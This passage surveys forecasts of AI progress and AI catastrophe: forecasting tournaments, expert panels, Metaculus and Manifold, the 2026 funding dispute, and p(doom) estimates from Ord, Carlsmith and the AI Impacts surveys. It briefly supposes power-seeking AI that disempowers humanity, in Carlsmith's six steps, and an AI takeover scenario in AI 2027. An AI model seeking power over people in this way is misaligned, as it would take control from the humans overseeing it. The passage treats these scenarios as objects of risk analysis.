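The experts' forecast for the olympiad was about as far off as Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters' was much further off. Across all four outcomes, the experts beat the superforecasters by about 6 bits on the logarithmic score, whereas Yudkowsky had beaten Christiano by one bit. A 6-bit lead would be a reason to trust the experts about 65 times as much on AI if the four outcomes were independent, but it should count for much less because faster-than-expected progress in language models drove all four results.

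The experts may have done better on AI because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, rather than because they understood AI better. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

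The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate short-range forecasters held a particular view of long-range risk, but accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of the various risks by 2100. This is a weak test, because only 38 questions had resolved, most had nothing to do with AI, and participants differed little in skill. Still, the result counts against dismissing AI risk because superforecasters have better records. In this tournament, their records were no better than the experts', and the more accurate participants were no less worried than the rest.

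### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger and broader project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and published the first results that November. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the project puts new questions every month to more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue the surveys through 2028.

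In the early surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress where they differed. Economists, computer scientists and industry staff gave much the same answers, but people within each group disagreed considerably. A quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

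Such numbers are easy to misread. The institute itself first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. An expert could have answered 23% whether they were almost certain of that share or merely thought it a decent guess, so the answer was not a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording.

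By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters had changed their minds more than the experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. For AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work, if it comes this century, the superforecasters now gave a date of 2047 and the experts 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

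Both groups still underestimated the pace of AI progress on a shorter-term question. They expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

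Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel gave lower forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. When more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median date was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

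Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025, described AI taking over most research and then becoming superintelligent within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts because nearly everyone else missed by more.

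Todd's scoring is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to compare, and several of them depend on the same fact, that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and kept going. He says he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but his numbers were still much too low. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but not how quickly it would affect the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

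### What a short-range record can support

A good record is a reason to trust someone's next forecast of the same kind. For a question about AI in 2028, the median forecast of many people with such records is probably the best available. After the misses of 2022 to 2026, though, it would be wise to check that median against the current trend and expect progress to be faster than forecast.

A record can also correct one of the inputs to a long-range estimate. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey in which experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely should put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a run of surprises persuades them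 that rapid progress is 60% likely, their estimate should rise to 6.8%. Correcting a mistaken view of AI's speed can therefore roughly double the estimate, which is important but far too small a change to explain why one group said 0.12% and another 20%.

For the rest of the disagreement, records offer very little help. People and programs that forecast well give quite different answers about the end of the century. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no earlier catastrophe prevented such AI from being built. AI systems now forecast well too. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), one matched the superforecasters on the institute's own test that July. The institute then asked four leading models about an AI catastrophe. Their answers for 2050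 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The medians for 2100, for a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity, compare as follows:

| Forecasters | Year | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.1% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 12% |
| Experts on the panel | 2026 | 5% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | 12.3% |

The panel's experts gave a figure less than half that of the tournament's experts, although AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. The panel has many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's experts included many effective altruists. It therefore helps to specify which experts are meant when citing "the experts" on AI risk.

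In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks the main open question about AI forecasters is how their success "decays" on unfamiliar kinds of questions, which is also an open question about human forecasters.

Surviving the next few years would be only weak evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is better. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 6% estimate made in 2022 would imply a 99.4% chance that humanity survives through 2030, and a 1% estimate would imply 99.9%. Survival through 2030 would therefore favor the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.005. Skeptics who assume that the world changes slowly will score well in almost every year, even shortly before a disaster.

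The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will gain another 3 bits over the superforecasters, mostly because they expected more of the technology.

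## Forecasting platforms and the dispute over their usefulness

Unlike forecasting tournaments, the websites Metaculus and Manifold take predictions all year, on thousands of questions. Rationalists and effective altruists do much of their forecasting there, and effective altruist donors helped fund both sites. In April 2026 a former top forecaster told those donors to stop, and dozens of other forecasters replied by describing how the predictions had and had not been useful.

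### How the two sites work

The physicist Anthony Aguirre helped start both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded some of the earliest technical research on AI safety and in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre* dates the nonprofit to 2014. Aguirre founded Metaculus with Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright in November 2015. In an interview with Filan (2025), he said he had meant Metaculus partly to serve the institute. He reasoned that people who want to steer the future need to know what is likely to happen and who is good at predicting it.

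Metaculus users enter a probability instead of placing a bet. For a question about a date, they spread their probability over the coming years. The site scores them once the answer is known. It also combines their forecasts into a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in 2021. Its users trade with play money. Anyone can write a question, and its writer usually decides how it resolves. As in Hanson's plan for betting on science, a program always quotes a price, so a market can run with only a few traders.

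Traders on Manifold can also give away secrets. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety was preparing a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* recounts that a market revealed the plan and that the center wanted the market deleted. One signatory who had heard when the statement would come out stayed up until 2 a.m. to bet as soon as it appeared.

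When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little". He had found that hardly any decision depends on whether an event is 70% or 80% likely. Writing the question was often more valuable, because it made people work out exactly what they needed to know.

A forecast changes a decision only if it crosses the point where another choice becomes better. Suppose leaving a city would cost a family $2,000, and being caught there by a war would be as bad as losing $200,000. They should leave if the chance of war is above 2,000/200,000, or 1%. A change in the forecast from 0.5% to 5% would therefore alter their decision, but a change from 70% to 80% would not. Aguirre recalled that Metaculus had given higher odds of war in Ukraine than most people expected, and he thought some people had moved out of the country because of that forecast.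 He also thought it mattered to AI safety whether Metaculus forecast general AI for 2030 or 2035.

### The date of general AI

Metaculus has asked since August 2020 when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. About 1,900 people had answered by late 2026, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave a median date of April 15, 2030. The question has detailed resolution criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a market of its own. A single program must be able to do four things:

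- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to tell it from a person;
- assemble a detailed model kit of a Ferrari, given a suitable robot body and the instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on the MMLU exam questions;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

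In the four years or so to early 2025, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five. It has since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Median date | Time away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | About 6½ years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | About 3½ years |

The first and last rows have the same median date, April 2030, but for the median to stay there, forecasters had to become considerably more confident that general AI was close. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. October 2026 passed without it. Removing the dates that had passed and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged would have left 75% of the probability and moved the median to the old 62.5% mark, somewhere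 between 2030 and 2038.

The forecasters may also have been different people. A group's median can move without anyone changing their mind, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows individuals. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and concludes that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

AI could meet the Metaculus criteria much later than it becomes able to do most human work, though many readers treat the two dates as the same. A program that could do every office job but could not build the model car would not count. Companies also have little reason to run a two-hour Turing test, and they train their models to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests. A judge could unmask such a model by asking for something its makers forbid. The exam questions and programming problems were hard in 2020 but no longer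 are, so the date now depends mainly on the Turing test and the model car. A forecaster who gives each a 70% chance by 2030, and treats them as independent, should give a 49% chance that AI will manage both.

The date could also come too early. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a program unable to develop new abilities could pass all four tests. Its few traders put a 76% chance on the question turning out too weak.

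The date a site reports also depends on how it summarizes its forecasts. Manifold's copy of the question has an expected date of 2036, although the criteria are the same. That figure is a mean, and distant dates affect a mean much more than a median. Moving a 10% chance from 2030 to 2090 raises the mean by six years but may not change the median.

### The case against more funding

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), he argued that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting without being able to name decisions that were demonstrably better as a result. He contrasted this with hens that no longer live in cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria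 charity.

Abramovitch compared forecasting to blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency, because in both cases enthusiasts start with a tool and look for a problem it can solve. If forecasts were useful, he argued, donors would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions. Instead they had paid for websites, software and even a programming language. Some donors defend risky grants by arguing that one great success can make up for many failures. He replied that this strategy only works if donors stop funding the failures.

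He attributed the continued funding to culture. In his view, forecasting is a game that suits rationalists and effective altruists because it lets them be right when others are wrong. He thought it also feels productive, even when someone is only moving a market from 57% to 53%. He said he had become no better at reasoning during his own time on Manifold.

The $100 million is a rough estimate. Abramovitch had not added up the grants, and he later wrote $125 million. Someone who defended the funding counted about $50 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, over nearly a decade, or about $5 million a year. Even that is a large sum to spend without a clear list of results. An employee of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, denied Abramovitch's claim that it had received millions and said that most of its income came from clients. Coefficient had closed its separate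 forecasting program by then, though it continued to fund forecasting in other ways.

### What the defenders offered

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". But he thought critics should compare his institute with think tanks and with data projects such as Our World in Data, which also bring small benefits to many readers. He pointed out that people choose careers and policies according to when they expect powerful AI, so it is worth finding out whose forecasts to trust.

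Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He wanted an estimate of how much money each improved decision was worth and how much the institute had contributed to it. Eva Vivalt, who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists, suggested something similar. If an organization spends $1 billion a year, uses forecasts for 1% of it and gets 10% more value from that part, the forecasts are worth $1 million a year. Both percentages are invented for this example, and nobody has measured the real ones, so defenders and critics can each choose figures that support their side.

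A Manifold user wrote a longer defense of current funding. He compared forecasting sites to Wikipedia, which is plainly worth its cost although nobody can trace most of its benefits. He also argued that forecasting draws people into effective altruism, some of whom then give to charity. His boldest claim was that forecasters probably reduce the chance of war between countries by 0.1%, which he valued at about $1 billion a year. He gave no evidence for the 0.1%, so the dollar figure has no support. Abramovitch replied that Manifold had taken about $6 million in investment, or some $6,000 per daily user, while about $5,000 can save a child's life. Those figures imply about 1,000 daily users, far fewer than Wikipedia has.

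The comparison is a little unfair to Manifold, since many people read a market's price without trading. The best example came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference center in Berkeley. He said he consulted markets every week and had used those on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate Lighthaven and how many emergency supplies to keep. Abramovitch found this interesting but did not change his mind.

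Another reader noticed that those markets have a milder form of the problem with betting on the end of the world. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nuclear weapon will destroy a city, and a 25% chance that money will be worthless if it does. A trader who pays c for a contract that pays 1 if the city is destroyed has a 7.5% chance of gaining 1 − c while money still has value, and a 90% chance of losing c. The fair price is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.90), or about 7.7%, which is a little lower than the probability someone would need to plan an evacuation.

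Some defenders thought forecasting was a good way to find talented people. A lawyer wrote that a strong record on Metaculus had led to work with the research group Epoch AI, including a report on how fast companies could increase robot production. Joel Becker, a former leader on Manifold, went on to METR, though he might have got there anyway. Abramovitch guessed that forecasting had led only five to ten people to roles they would not otherwise have had.

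Yudkowsky, who supports prediction markets in general, was pessimistic about using them for AI. He asked why the superforecasters Open Philanthropy had paid for did worse than either he or Christiano at predicting AI's performance on the mathematics olympiad, and whether anyone had fixed the problem. He suspected that these superforecasters had no inside view of AI. Because nobody can settle a bet on extinction, he also thought people who work on AI might not be able to do much with such markets.

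### Uses by companies and governments

Rosenberg said that his institute had informed AI companies' policies on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. As public evidence, he noted that the institute had given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and to government AI bodies in the US and Britain, and that the International AI Safety Report cites its research. This evidence shows that officials were interested, but not that the institute's work changed anyone's decisions.

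The clearest public case of forecasts influencing a decision involves Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg wrote that these results partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the foundation's public announcement cites the tournament. The decision was sensible, but Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the institute's research and was therefore unusually receptive to its findings.

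The Swift Centre employee said that the consultancy had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. These clients paid for the work, which is better evidence of demand than a grant would be. But the employee did not name the clients or describe a decision they had changed.

One reader thought superforecasters were so wrong about the risk of extinction that the institute might have made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological weapons and hacking, subjects on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

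Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, came to a similar conclusion to Abramovitch. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), he writes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact". Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried internal prediction markets, but only on a small scale. Schwarz himself cancelled a trip in February 2020 after reading about COVID-19 on Metaculus. In the best-documented successes, as in this one, one person made a practical choice without having to persuade a committee. Abramovitch was therefore wrong if he meant that forecasts never change decisions, but right that funders have little public evidence that forecasts change important ones.

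### Scenarios as an alternative

Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster, largely agreed with Abramovitch about the record so far. He had changed his own work and co-written the *AI 2027* scenario with four others. In the comments on Abramovitch's post, he wrote that he was much more excited about such work than about collecting percentages from people who had each spent little time on a question. He thought the main value of such work was in new ways of thinking about a problem.

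*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI agents speed up its own research, a Chinese rival steals its best model, and the company must decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. Readers can see how one event leads to the next and dispute individual steps, which is hard to do with a median date. The scenario reached many more people than a typical Metaculus question, and one commenter believed the US vice president had read it.

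However, a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has 20 steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Readers may also mistake the story for its authors' best guess. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's own median date for general AI was at one point around 2031. He and Kokotajlo moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. On November 10, 2026, their organization's blog carried the headline that the "intelligence explosion" looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

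Abramovitch disliked this kind of forecasting too. He expected the scenario's aggressive predictions to fail and make AI safety researchers look like the boy who cried wolf. The scenario has a robot economy filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and he offered to bet that it would cover less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032. Lifland shared the worry, but thought readers would forgive a scenario that got the order of events right but their speed wrong.

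Lifland still helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and revenue. It is meant to show whether AI is progressing faster than people expected and to identify the most accurate forecasters. He said the predictions were not meant to guide decisions directly. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. He called his decision to run the survey again "borderline".

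### Sports betting and second thoughts

While effective altruists argued about grants, private investors put billions of dollars into prediction markets. In May 2024, Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* explained why so few people used them. Two years later, Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which began as an offshore cryptocurrency market, had grown very large. The Mozilla Foundation expected total betting to pass $300 billion in 2026, and Abramovitch put it at about $500 billion a year.

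Sport accounts for most of the growth. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is on sport, according to Asterisk, and over 80% of the money traded on Polymarket is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Levine (2026) explains in *Matt Levine's Money Stuff* that companies like Kalshi offer a way to bet on sport that avoids state gambling rules. Using a University of Bristol study, Gouker (2026) calculated in *World Cup Broadcasts Averaged Almost One Prediction Market Logo Per Minute* that viewers of the 2026 World Cup saw about 0.9 prediction-market logos a minute.

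To find useful markets, Schwarz removed sport, entertainment, cryptocurrency and similar subjects from about 194,000 markets, then sorted the remainder by whether anyone might act on the answer. This left 6,797 markets, with about $466 million in trades a month. That is 1% to 2% of all betting, if the total is between $300 billion and $500 billion a year. He found that markets with heavier trading tended to have more accurate prices if they lasted at least 90 days, but there was no clear relationship in shorter ones.

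AI attracted only about $25 million of this betting. Kalshi runs weekly markets on which company has the best model, and settles them using a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. Schwarz could not imagine that these markets would help anyone choose a model or write a law. He thought people would rather ask an AI chatbot, which can explain its forecast and answer further questions. He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But readers of forecasts usually want reasons as well as a number.

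More money has also given people more reason to cheat. Commenters on Abramovitch's post mentioned an investigation into whether someone had tampered with an airport thermometer used to settle a Polymarket bet. A gambler can interfere with a bet on a fact about nature by changing the measurement, though Hanson had thought such bets were safe from interference. Other commenters mentioned that gamblers had sent death threats to the journalist Emanuel Fabian over a missile-strike report that affected their bets.

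Many of the people who had promoted prediction markets meet every year at Manifest, a festival for forecasters that Manifold helps to host. Hanson, Silver and Scott Alexander were among the guests in 2025. By the 2026 festival, held at Lighthaven on June 12–14, enthusiasts had the large, busy markets they had wanted for years, but some were uneasy about them. One forecaster who had worked for a prediction market was no longer sure that such markets did more good than harm, because of bankruptcies and domestic violence linked to gambling.

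Alexander felt partly responsible for the gambling boom, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." He said in his defense that in 2021 it had not seemed plausible that a US administration would keep the usual restrictions on sports gambling but let prediction markets ignore them, and joked that he wished some forecasting tool could have given him the probability.

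## P(doom), from forum surveys to public debate

Forecasting sites can't score a prediction of human extinction, but people who work on AI risk have exchanged such predictions for almost twenty years. Tim Tyler, a programmer, appears to have coined the term p(doom) in a LessWrong comment in May 2009, using the standard notation for a probability. The term began as a dark joke among rationalists and was appearing in newspapers by 2023.

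### The first surveys

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
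| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

By these medians, wars were six times as likely as AI to kill a billion people but slightly less likely to kill everyone. The median for AI was the same for both outcomes, which suggests that respondents expected an AI that could kill a billion people to kill everyone else too.

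Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most academics.

Scott Alexander began surveying LessWrong's readers in 2009. His questionnaires asked them to assign probabilities to many claims, including that humanity would reach 2100 without a disaster that killed most people. Readers who responded every year got used to putting numbers on such questions.

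### Ord's one in ten

The best-known early estimate came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by "unaligned" AI at 1 in 10. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, permanent collapse or permanent tyranny.

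Ord warned that his figures showed only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, a researcher who reviewed the figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly precise. One reader suggested that the factor of three might come from rounding each risk to the nearest power of ten. An estimate of 1 in 10 would then cover risks from about 3% to 32%, a factor of √10 (about 3.2) in either direction.

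MichaelA also couldn't tell which disasters Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covered. An AI might seize power for itself, obey a dictator who wanted to rule forever, or gradually take over decisions that people handed to it. Ord discussed all three but gave a single figure. If it covered only an AI that seizes power, his total for AI should have been higher.

Some of Ord's conclusions needed only rough numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guessed that the total risk would fall by about a tenth if great powers could never fight each other. A tenth of his 1/6 estimate is 1/60, far more than the risk from asteroids. He inferred that effective altruists should take people who work on international peace as seriously as people who track asteroids. Both guesses could be several times too high without changing that conclusion.

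### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into parts. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021, is about AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He gave a credence for each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

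| Step, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
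| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that skipped a step. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%, but he left the original steps unchanged.

He didn't trust the total very much. Using the lowest and highest credences he found plausible for each step, he got a range from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also knew that people hesitate to give any step a very high credence, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower total. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three steps with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This check is weak because he already knew the six-step total.

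The steps are more useful than the total because they let two people see where they disagree. Someone who puts the third step at 10% but accepts the rest of Carlsmith's figures gets a total of 1.3%. The two can then argue about how hard it is to build safe AI.

The steps also show that Carlsmith could have given very different values for his p(doom), depending on what he assumed, without changing his beliefs. His unconditional estimate, which allows for the possibility that nobody can build such systems by 2070, is 5.1%. His estimate conditional on people being able to build them is 5.1/65, or 7.9%. If we also assume that his second and third steps have happened, it is 5.1/20.8, or 25%. If we further assume that the systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, it is 38%.

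Lists of famous people's p(doom) rarely distinguish between answers to different questions. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence. In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In a headline, a newspaper reported the 50% figure and called Christiano the creator of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after he had left the company.

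### Misquoting the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading machine learning conferences. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) summarizes that year's results, starting with forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Campaigners were more interested in two questions about extinction.

AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It asked another random group about the same outcome arising specifically from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Since different people answered the two questions, nobody necessarily contradicted themselves,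 but the results show that a change of wording can double such an estimate.

The technology critic Tristan Harris described the second result on his website as showing that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a similar claim in *Time*. Both left out "disempowerment", which covers futures where people survive but don't hold power, and used the higher of the two medians.

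They also wrote as if the survey covered AI researchers in general. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* points out that AI Impacts invited 4,271 people, 738 replied, and only 162 answered this question. The 50% therefore refers to 81 people. The article calls this a 4% response rate, which is misleadingly low because AI Impacts showed the question to only some of the respondents. The survey's overall response rate of 17% is the better figure, but it is still low enough that respondents may have been unusually worried or unusually calm.

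AI Impacts' next survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was again 5%, but high answers from some researchers raised the mean to 14.4%.

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave the 5% as an average, which most readers would take to be the mean. The news site Semafor wrote that a majority saw a 5% chance, but those researchers had said 5% *or more*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey itself, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

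### The case for stating a number

If someone says only that AI poses a "significant risk", listeners can't tell whether they mean 1% or 50%. Carlsmith gave numbers mainly for this reason, although he thought his steps were too loosely worded for a prediction market. MichaelA valued Ord's table because readers could easily see where they disagreed with it.

Lina Khan's experience supports them. Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered AI experts, since many people who consider themselves very worried would say 15%. If she had just said she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she and her listeners meant different things by the word.

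A deeper argument is that people who act under uncertainty can't avoid probabilities. *The Bayesian Mindset*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains the theorems behind this argument. Roughly, if a person's choices are consistent with each other, they match the choices the person would make by assigning probabilities and maximizing expected value. If not, the choices work against each other in some way. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if an AI passes a test, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it fails, has spent $1.20 to receive $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and people avoid it if the prices they accept follow the rules of probability.

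Suppose officials would pay $10 trillion to avoid a disaster, but they reject a $10 billion safety program that would halve the risk of it. The program is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. Unless they have some other objection, they are acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if they refuse to name a figure. Some officials do name one. To weigh the interests of future generations, the Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006 to estimate the costs of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. That comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, over a century.

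However, the theorems only show that a person's probabilities should be consistent with each other. Someone who gives doom a 1% chance and survival 99% is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who gives doom 90% and survival 10%. The theorems also don't require anyone to write the numbers down, as Cold Takes acknowledges. Whether writing them down improves decisions is a question about human psychology, and one of the best-known rationalists was skeptical early on that it does.

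### Yudkowsky and the collider

Three days after the 2008 Oxford conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), an essay prompted by one of its talks. It describes the speaker's argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that physicists were about to switch on. Several papers had shown that the collider could not destroy the world. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that those papers contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world, for an overall chance of at least 1 in a million.

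Yudkowsky agreed that the safety papers might be wrong, but he objected to the figures because nobody had calculated either of them. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He thought made-up figures make shaky reasoning look authoritative and distract people from the general rule they are proposing, here a ban on any physics experiment that rests on a fallible argument. The figures also make it seem that another paper could settle the matter, even though the speaker could have made the same argument against any safety paper, however good.

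He compared judgment under uncertainty to catching a ball. A player who stopped to calculate where it would land would probably do worse than one who just ran for it. Likewise, he suggested that a person with only a gut feeling should usually leave it as a feeling.

Yudkowsky admitted that this left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him far more than the collider did. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He accepted the inconsistency until he could find a way to be more accurate, rather than adjust a number just to remove it.

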